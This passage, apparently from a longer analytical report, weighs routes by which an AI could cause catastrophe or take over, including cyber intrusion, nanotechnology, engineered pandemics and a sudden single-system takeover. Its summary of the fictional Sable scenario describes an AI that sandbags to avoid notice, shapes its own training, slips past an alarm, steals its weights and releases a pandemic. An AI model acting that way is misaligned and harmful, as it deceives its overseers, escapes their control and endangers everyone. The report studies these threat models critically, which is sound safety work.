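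An intruder would look for cases where those assumptions fail. The proofs cover only the code that the test programs use, and they rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. A real chip may behave differently from the model, and most servers use other kinds of chips. The specification may also be wrong or too weak. A program that never crashed could satisfy this specification even if it gave every customer's records to anyone who asked.

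People can also set up a flawless program badly. AISI had AI models examine a test copy of its research platform for two weeks, and the models helped staff find a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A proof about the platform's code wouldn't have ruled out this error, and a proof also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

### Encryption and isolation

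Most encryption depends on problems that mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, to be hard, so it is a less firm limit than it looks. Such beliefs, like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, could turn out to be false. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

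The replacement standards aren't beyond question either. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on two of them, which would require a quantum computer. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind them and poses no real-world risk today. Some encryption has been proven secure against any intelligence. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the content except its maximum length. Few people use this method because they have to deliver and protect all those keys.

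Physically isolating a computer from all networks prevents an AI on the internet from reaching it directly. But people still have to update isolated computers and move data in and out of them. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant after somebody carried it into the plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Isolation is also inconvenient, so organisations tend to reserve it for the systems they care about most, which are the ones an AI would have to enter to disarm a government.

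### Attack and defence over time

A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, so a thorough enough search would eventually find them all. Most programs do change, however, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose developers add a flaws each month and find a fraction r of those already there. The number of undiscovered flaws, N, settles where discoveries balance additions:

N = a / r

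With 20 new flaws a month and a discovery rate of 10 per cent, N is 200. If customers take two months to install each fix, another 40 flaws are publicly known but still unpatched on their computers, for a total of 240. If AI raises the discovery rate to 50 per cent, N eventually falls to 40 and the total to 80.

The first two months are more dangerous. Developers find 100 flaws in the first month and 60 in the second, but customers haven't installed the fixes yet. The total is still 240, but 160 of those flaws are now public instead of 40, so attackers no longer have to discover them. AI can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, even if both sides have the same models. If AI also doubled the amount of new code without making it safer, the long-run total would be 160 instead of 80. With the original amount of code, the long-run total would be about 41 if customers installed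 fixes within a day.

The events of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. He still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He explained that attackers could now exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that people had tolerated for too long.

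Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because of free attack software combined with cheap, capable AI models. This is evidence that AI is already helping attackers, but mostly against organisations that neglect ordinary precautions.

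Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers much more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital can't let one restart its servers at any time. Chismon's argument is strong for now, but it depends partly on how much people trust AI agents, and that trust could change.

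Defenders also have advantages. They can examine their own code before releasing it, while an outsider may never see it. AI companies can also give them new models early, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview from general release. British officials have used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws, although DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that a high test score doesn't necessarily lead to real repairs. Formal verification may help defenders most, because a proof still holds against later, more capable attackers as long as nobody changes the code.

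In the long run, AI will probably favour defenders whose software is new, well maintained and quick to update. Many other organisations have old medical scanners or factory controllers that they can't easily replace. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. Many will fail to do so. An escaped AI looking for any weak network would therefore have many to choose from for years, even if the best-guarded networks became harder to enter.

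### From a network to a catastrophe

An intruder who has taken over a power company's office network can read its email and may be able to stop it sending bills. To cause a blackout, the intruder also has to reach the equipment that controls the power and learn how to operate it. A lasting blackout would require defeating the engineers who try to restore the supply as well. In simplified form:

P(lasting harm) = P(entry) × P(control, given entry) × P(lasting harm, given control)

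If these probabilities are 50, 20 and 10 per cent, the plan succeeds 1 per cent of the time. An AI that could break into any network would raise this only to 2 per cent. Unlimited skill at intrusion can't make up for low chances at the other steps, though the same AI might be good at those too.

In December 2015, hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a notice from late 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could kill people, especially if they hit hospitals, but a country that can still run its equipment by hand can usually recover.

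AI could make recovery harder by attacking many places at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would come to about $1.7 million. Engineers who could restore one region's electricity might struggle if the telephones, fuel supplies and water pumps failed on the same day. The attacks would be less likely to all succeed if the first victims warned the others or if the networks differed enough that each needed its own plan.

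An intruder in an army's network might read the army's plans, delay its messages or forge an order, but wouldn't command the army, because soldiers can refuse a strange order or check it by another route. This protection weakens as armies let software control more of their weapons. Intrusion is more directly useful to an AI that wants money, computing power or a copy of its own weights, because all of these are already on computers. An AI that took over a data centre could run there until the owners noticed and cut the power.

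An intruder in a laboratory's network could obtain research data and perhaps control some automated equipment. To make a dangerous pathogen, the intruder would still need suitable materials, working equipment and some way to do the physical work.

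## Biological design and molecular machines

An AI that designed a new organism or a microscopic machine would still need people or equipment to make it. How much this would limit the AI depends on what it designed. Some writers expect a superintelligence to quickly build self-replicating machines better than living cells, something no human laboratory has come close to doing. A weaker claim is that AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic, perhaps just by helping more people do what trained biologists can already do.

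Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines guide molecules into exact positions. In principle, such machines could copy themselves, so one could become a vast number.

### Yudkowsky's "lower bound"

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes how a sufficiently intelligent AI might kill everyone. It gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines made of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone at the same moment.

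Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" because he thinks a superintelligence would find a method at least as good. He bases it on calculations of what nanotechnology could do at a minimum, given the laws of physics. Those calculations don't show how much an AI could build by a particular date.

The scenario requires an extraordinary ability to design things so well that they work almost at once. Superpersuasion is unnecessary because any willing stranger could mix the proteins.

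### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they find such machines plausible in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with living cells, which are full of working machinery. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside the cell at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, can assemble an enormous variety of them from genetic instructions. Some pond algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day, so microscopic, solar-powered, self-replicating factories are possible.

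They go on to argue that an intelligent designer could do much better than evolution, which can't plan ahead or start again from scratch. One of the nerves connecting a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs all the way down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up again, about 15 feet in total. Giraffes inherited this layout from fish, in which the route was short. Evolution is also slow. If a mutation gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage s in a population of size N, the number of generations it takes to spread to everyone is about

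2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. (For a population of a million, the supplement gives 2,763 generations, but its own formula gives 921. The error doesn't affect the argument.) It is even harder for changes that help only in combination to spread. If five genes are useful only together, and each is present in a tenth of a population, about one individual in 100,000 has all five.

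Yudkowsky and Soares also think that life evolved to use a weak building material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Weak forces make proteins easy to modify by small mutations, which suits evolution, but an engineer could use something stronger. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a forum reply, objects that "strength" has several meanings. A material can resist stretching, crushing or sudden blows, and a large diamond crystal resists blows less well than some materials made of protein. A footnote in the supplement concedes that diamond is fragile. So engineers could probably improve on biology, but a diamond machine would not be better in every way.

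To estimate how much room there is for improvement, the supplement uses an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed in 1998. The cell is a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire, a thousandth of a millimetre across, that holds compressed oxygen. Freitas calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure, but assumed only 1,000 to leave a wide safety margin. At that pressure, it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. With enough of them in your blood, you could hold your breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work.

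Freitas drew on *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what machines built with atomic precision could do. A later design of this kind is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, about a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule. Drexler made cautious assumptions. For example, he studied computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. He also calculated that tiny factories could copy themselves in about an hour. If the first weighed a trillionth of a gram, 60 doublings would produce a tonne of factories in two and a half days, provided they never ran short of materials or energy.

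Such calculations are sensitive to their assumptions. Freitas once estimated that self-replicating machines could, at their fastest, consume all life on Earth in under three days. According to the supplement, this estimate relied on a mistaken assumption about radiation damage, and the true limit might be three hours or thirty days.

### From possible to soon

Living cells prove that self-replicating machines can exist, but not that anything better can. The evidence for machines that outdo cells consists of calculations like Drexler's. These may well be right, but they describe a finished machine and leave out how long it would take to build one starting from today's tools.

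One of the supplement's examples shows how long this can take. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube of material 1/200 of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was physically possible because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Data storage has since had more than 60 years of progress, one of the fastest sustained improvements in the history of technology. The supplement compares Feynman's cube with a memory card that stores 1/57 as much in a storage element 0.6 millimetres wide. If that element is also roughly a cube, it is about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's. He was right about what was possible and about the direction of progress, but industry still hasn't reached the density he described.

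Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people did this work at human speed. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people, and they regard nanotechnology as a problem that can mostly be solved by thinking. They call this their "best guess".

### Ten months with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) looked into what had become of the research. According to titotal, Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021, but scientists had already studied diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by pressing molecules together in exactly the right places. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to do this. They planned to show by 2023 that they could assemble complex structures in bulk,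 and to be selling nanofactories by 2030.

The project produced a list of publications, all of them theoretical as far as titotal could tell. One paper considered how to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, you can't just pick something up and let go. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away, which may well pull the brick off too. In the paper's simulations, even the better of two tool designs failed four times out of five. In a later simulation the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. The tools would also react with one another if they touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

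Only one experimental team joined the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic. His group spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. Without clear images of the atoms, the group couldn't have told whether it had moved them. It switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch made of atoms. The collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

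A superintelligence might avoid such failures by simulating everything first, but accurate simulation takes a lot of computation. One standard high-accuracy method in chemistry takes time proportional to the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. Researchers use faster approximations, but titotal notes that even these can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

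Yudkowsky has a good answer to part of this. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and then AlphaFold 2 predicted their shapes on ordinary computers. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century, rather than by solving the underlying physics. Nobody has a comparable collection for diamond machines, because nobody has made any. An AI could look for shortcuts in the physics, but to learn as AlphaFold did, it would first have to run a lot of experiments.

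At the current rate of research, titotal expects Drexler's kind of nanotechnology to take at least 60 years, if it ever arrives. This prediction leaves out the rapid AI self-improvement that Yudkowsky expects. The evidence from Moriarty's project is also limited to human researchers working on one small, underfunded effort. It still weakens the case for quick success, because practical difficulties that the theorists hadn't foreseen stopped the team.

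### Designing without trial and error

*Contra EY*, a reply published a week after Yudkowsky's essay, argues that his scenario implicitly assumes an AI that needs no trial and error. It gives examples of how long people took to develop new technologies. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but 36 years had passed since researchers first synthesised the kind of molecule it used. The Wright brothers built a working aeroplane in four years, and mass production took another 23. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need about 30 years to become independent of human labour, however intelligent it was.

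That conclusion goes further than the examples support. Those decades include time people spent looking for money, waiting for customers and working on other things, so they don't show how few experiments would have been enough. The essay also cites limits of AlphaFold that later programs have partly overcome, such as its inability to predict how proteins bind to other molecules.

A simple model shows what greater intelligence could and couldn't do. Suppose a project has k stages that have to follow one another, each test takes a time t, and each design has an independent probability p of working. The expected time is

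T = kt / p

With 50 stages, one-week tests and a 10 per cent success rate, the project takes 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. An AI whose designs worked half the time would need 100 weeks, and one whose designs always worked would need 50. An AI with a 10 per cent success rate could also finish in about 50 weeks if it had enough equipment to test 50 designs at once, because the chance that at least one worked at each stage would be 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9^50).

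To finish in a few days, the AI would also have to find a route with far fewer stages or make the tests much faster. It might do either, but we can't infer this from its intelligence without knowing more about the project. We can't conclude from the model that a 30-year delay is guaranteed or that the AI would finish a nanofactory within a week.

*AGI Ruin* itself stresses how much people depend on trial and error. Yudkowsky thinks AI alignment is so dangerous mainly because humanity has to get it right on the "first critical try", whereas scientists normally have unlimited retries. The AI he describes would face a similar problem if a failed attempt alerted people to what it was doing. But a batch of proteins that did nothing would alert nobody, and the AI could order another. Secrecy would become harder as the AI needed more batches, better instruments and more people to operate them.

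### The route through proteins

Moriarty's difficulties with diamond count less against Drexler than they might seem to, because Drexler proposed starting with proteins. In 1981 he suggested that scientists first learn to design proteins, then use them to build machines that could put other molecules in place. Protein design proved so difficult that this route was blocked for about 40 years.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that machine learning has removed the obstacle to these technologies, since programs can now both predict the shapes of existing proteins and design new ones. He expects AI to determine how fast the work goes from here, because design will again be the slowest part. But he writes that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices still to come. He also rejects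 the popular image of tiny fingers picking up single atoms. In the machines he has in mind, parts hold reactive molecules in the right position, and the molecules react through ordinary chemistry.

It is unclear whether proteins can get around the difficulties with harder materials. titotal asks what would stop two tools from sticking together, even if protein machines held them. A soft, wobbly protein might also hold a tool less steadily than the computer-controlled instruments that laboratories already have. Drexler could reply that the intermediate generations of devices are meant to solve such problems one at a time. That is a reasonable plan for an industry, but it is very different from an AI going from a beaker of proteins to diamond machines almost at once.

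Drexler has thought about this technology for longer than almost anyone. He says readers can largely set it aside when thinking about AI, because he expects robotics, greater production capacity and automated research to have broadly similar effects.

### When a favourite mechanism fails

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument" of their book. The book's takeover scenario doesn't use such technology, and they say humanity would lose even if none existed.

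Readers of titotal's post argued over whether losing its best-known example should weaken the conclusion. One of them imagined a passenger, Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An engineer tells her that the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She may be right, the reader said, but we should now trust her prediction at least a little less.

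Someone replied that this misdescribes the argument, and that the real prediction is that a brilliant saboteur is aboard. A boiler explosion is just one example of how someone could sabotage a ship, and the danger never depended on it. The first reader still objected that if Alice's side had offered the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten had turned out to be impossible, everyone should surely become less worried, so the failure of one should also make them somewhat less worried.

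Probability theory mostly supports the first reader, though the size of the change can vary a great deal. Suppose a saboteur could sink the ship through the boilers with probability a, or by some other method with an independent probability b. The chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a is 50 per cent and b is 80 per cent, the total is 90 per cent, and ruling out the boilers lowers it only to 80. If b is instead 20 per cent, ruling them out lowers the total from 60 per cent to 20. How much the failure of nanotechnology would matter therefore depends on how good the other methods are, and we can't learn that from the claim that a superintelligence would think of something.

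A forecaster who was confident that AI could cause disaster through rapid nanotechnology, and turned out to be wrong, may also be overconfident about other routes to disaster. But nobody has ruled out rapid nanotechnology, and the evidence that titotal collected only makes it less likely.

Ruling out nanotechnology would weaken other parts of the argument more than the claim that AI could win. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nanotechnology could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, even if that owner was only months ahead. Nanotechnology would also explain how everyone could die at the same moment and why the AI wouldn't need people afterwards. Without it or something equally powerful, an AI would probably need a longer lead, more help from people, and a plan that left them more time to react.

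### Designing viruses

Viruses already replicate, so an engineered pandemic wouldn't require anyone to invent a self-replicating machine. A virus is much simpler than Yudkowsky's nanofactory, since it carries little more than instructions and uses the infected cell's machinery to copy itself.

AI can now write some of those instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Both models learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. In laboratory tests, 16 of the designs worked. These viruses can't infect people. The researchers started from a well-studied natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA, whereas a common gut bacterium has more than four million.

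The novelty of the designs is harder to judge. The review describes the 16 genomes as substantially new, but also reports that the working viruses Evo 2 produces stay evolutionarily close to known ones. The model seems to have made unusual relatives of a familiar virus rather than a new kind of organism. The review adds that limited novelty doesn't remove the safety concern, which is surely right, since a virus can be dangerous without being very new. The result is important evidence that AI can design whole genomes that work, but weak evidence about pandemics. To spread among people, a virus would have to survive their immune systems and pass from one person to another, and these abilities are much harder to test than whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish.

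The researchers also had to make and test their designs. They had a laboratory and the skills to use it, and many people who might want to start a pandemic have neither.

### Helping novices in the laboratory

AI could also help novices without inventing anything new. Developers' thresholds for biological weapons already cover this kind of help, known as uplift. Two studies from February 2026 measured it, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

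The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested people in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave a random half of them access to the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

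| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Researchers' assumption for the core sequence | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Outside forecasters' prediction for the core sequence | 12.0% | 27.0% |

Nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a small harm, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

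So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. The experts had, however, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

The AI help that worked so well on a computer did less at the laboratory bench, partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Participants who used AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

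Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical skill that is hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to build a bomb. He is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and he worked with explosives rather than organisms. But the laboratory trial partly supports their argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for anyone without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Other parts of the work were much harder than the experts had expected, so tacit knowledge seems to be a barrier to some steps and not others.

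The trial probably understates how much AI could help novices now. Its models are more than a year old, newer ones make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The tasks were also separate exercises, so even the people who passed them hadn't carried out a whole project.

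### What a superintelligence would add

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that a superintelligence might hardly make the world more dangerous if ordinary people with ordinary software could cause a catastrophe. The paper divides any threat into a central system, which decides what to do, and peripheral systems, such as weapons, laboratories and words, which act on the world. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that the danger lies mainly in the peripheral systems. Stalin, for example, wasn't superintelligent, but he had the Soviet security apparatus. He couldn't have killed a million people if he had been just as intelligent but living in Switzerland without it.

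He also offers a calculation. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has an independent probability P of doing it in any given year. The time by which civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of having ended is

ln(0.5) / (N · ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.693 / (N · P)

With 3,000 such people and a yearly probability of one in a million each, this median lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these people would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 such people, the median would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

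The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many people could end civilisation, or whether anyone could. The surprising result also assumes that the superintelligence is about as dangerous as one person. Sotos considers a far more dangerous one, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it would equal about 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to 3,000 people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that the world is likely to have 50,000 people with this ability before it has such a machine. Even then, by his formula, adding the machine would still halve the median, from about 14 years to 7.

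His argument is more convincing about what to do first. The formula shows that AI could raise the risk just by making people more capable. If it made each of the 3,000 people 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the median would fall from 231 years to 165, even if the AI had no goals of its own. It could raise the risk more by increasing the number of people who had the ability at all. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Sotos expects this danger to come first, because a program that is good only at biology will probably exist before a superintelligence, which would need to be good at biology too.

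Better control of laboratories and materials would help against both human attackers and a misaligned AI. Sotos argues that such defences are worthwhile even against a superintelligence. However quickly it made a plan, it might have to wait for physical things that didn't exist yet, and people could use that time to stop it.

### Mass death and extinction

A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive. In 2025, three researchers at RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear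 war, disease and climate change.

They concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move toward the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to produce enormous quantities of them while evading international monitoring.

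The researchers considered disease a plausible route to extinction, though a very difficult one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For fewer than 5,000 of 8.1 billion people to survive, the death rate would have to exceed 99.9999 per cent. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the disease, so an AI would also have to find and kill people it never reached.

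According to Vermeer, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Skill at biological design is not on this list, although it would help with the second requirement. The fourth is particularly hard to meet. *Contra EY* points out that even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways and ships, and a data centre depends on far more. An AI that had survival as a goal would have to replace all that labour before killing the people who do it, while one without that goal might not last long enough to kill everyone.

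The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The group also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers had thought of.

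The objection is correct that taking control requires much less killing than extinction does. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb more cities. An AI that released a disease would still need some way to make the survivors obey.

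## Sudden takeover by a single system

In the argument that assumes the most capability, one AI takes over the world before anyone can stop it. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" scenario is one version, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. It has five premises.

| Premise | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| One system gets far ahead | Improve faster than any rival can catch up |
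| It turns its lead into technology or influence before others respond | Achieve more in weeks or months than whole industries and governments can in the same time |
| It stays undetected | Hide its plans from its developers, and its activities from everyone else, until it is ready |
| Its first attempt works | Carry out a plan it can't rehearse, against opponents who adapt |
| It can then do without human labour | Run and repair power stations, chip factories and everything they depend on |

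For most of these premises to hold, the AI has to outdo everyone who might oppose it, including people with AI of their own. Being better than the best human isn't enough for that, though none of the premises requires omnipotence.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. In his terms, an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other resources put it far enough ahead to dominate the world completely. A big lead in one technology may not be enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't take over the world or stop the Soviet Union from building one. Bostrom thinks an AI might be more willing than a government to use such an advantage, since it wouldn't have to deal with internal disagreements.

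He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI to gain this advantage:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent
- strategising, or planning for distant goals against clever opponents
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity, or doing work that earns money

An AI might not need all six superpowers at the start, because with the first, skill at improving itself, it could acquire the others. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI does this, prepares in secret, and strikes only when it no longer needs secrecy. He also points out that an agent's power over the future depends not just on how great its abilities are, but on how they compare with those of agents with different goals.

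### The story of Sable

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a detailed story of this kind. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory, thinks mostly in lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more computers it runs on. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a video retelling*, Galvanic has Sable work on mathematics problems for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips, during which it has more than a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

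Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that one of Galvanic's alarms fails to go off. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. It solves some easier problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

Kraus (2025) outlines the rest of the scenario in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare. Sable steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody is monitoring, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

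Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately did not give Sable a general ability to build things atom by atom during the takeover, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Tiny molecular machines appear only in the last chapter. They describe these machines in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* as their best guess about technology near the limits of physics. They also chose what they consider an unusually slow and comprehensible takeover. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, then skipped to the ending.

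Even without atom-by-atom manufacturing, the story makes the strong assumptions that no other AI is as capable as Sable, that one copy escapes undetected, and that nobody traces the pandemic to an AI. In the video retelling, Sable uses more familiar technology, reasoning in words and running as many separate copies. AI in Context concludes that a risky scenario may not need a major breakthrough in how AI works. Using familiar technology makes the story less dependent on one design, but it doesn't make the rest of the world easier to defeat.

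### Getting far ahead

An AI could get far ahead if each improvement made the next one easier. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022). He examines a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and the AI put into improving it, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Let I be the AI's intelligence, counted as 1 when the AI contributes as much to the work as its developers do. If the developers' effort stays constant, the total effort is proportional to 1 + I. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

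dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

He sets k so that the developers alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months. With the AI helping, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and then becomes infinite. No real quantity would become infinite, but the model might describe the early growth correctly.

The result depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. The AI starts improving at the same speed in all three of these cases:

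| As the AI becomes more intelligent, recalcitrance | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | Just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | More than 2,000 years |

Bostrom bases his assumption on the history of computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years. He supposes that the effort behind this was roughly constant. Thorstad replies that it took 18 times as much research effort to keep chips improving at that rate in 2014 as in 1971, because researchers had already found the easier improvements. He also warns against extending a period of rapid growth indefinitely. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

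Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Linear gains are less reassuring in a contest than they sound, because each extra 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The odds therefore grow exponentially when the rating grows linearly.

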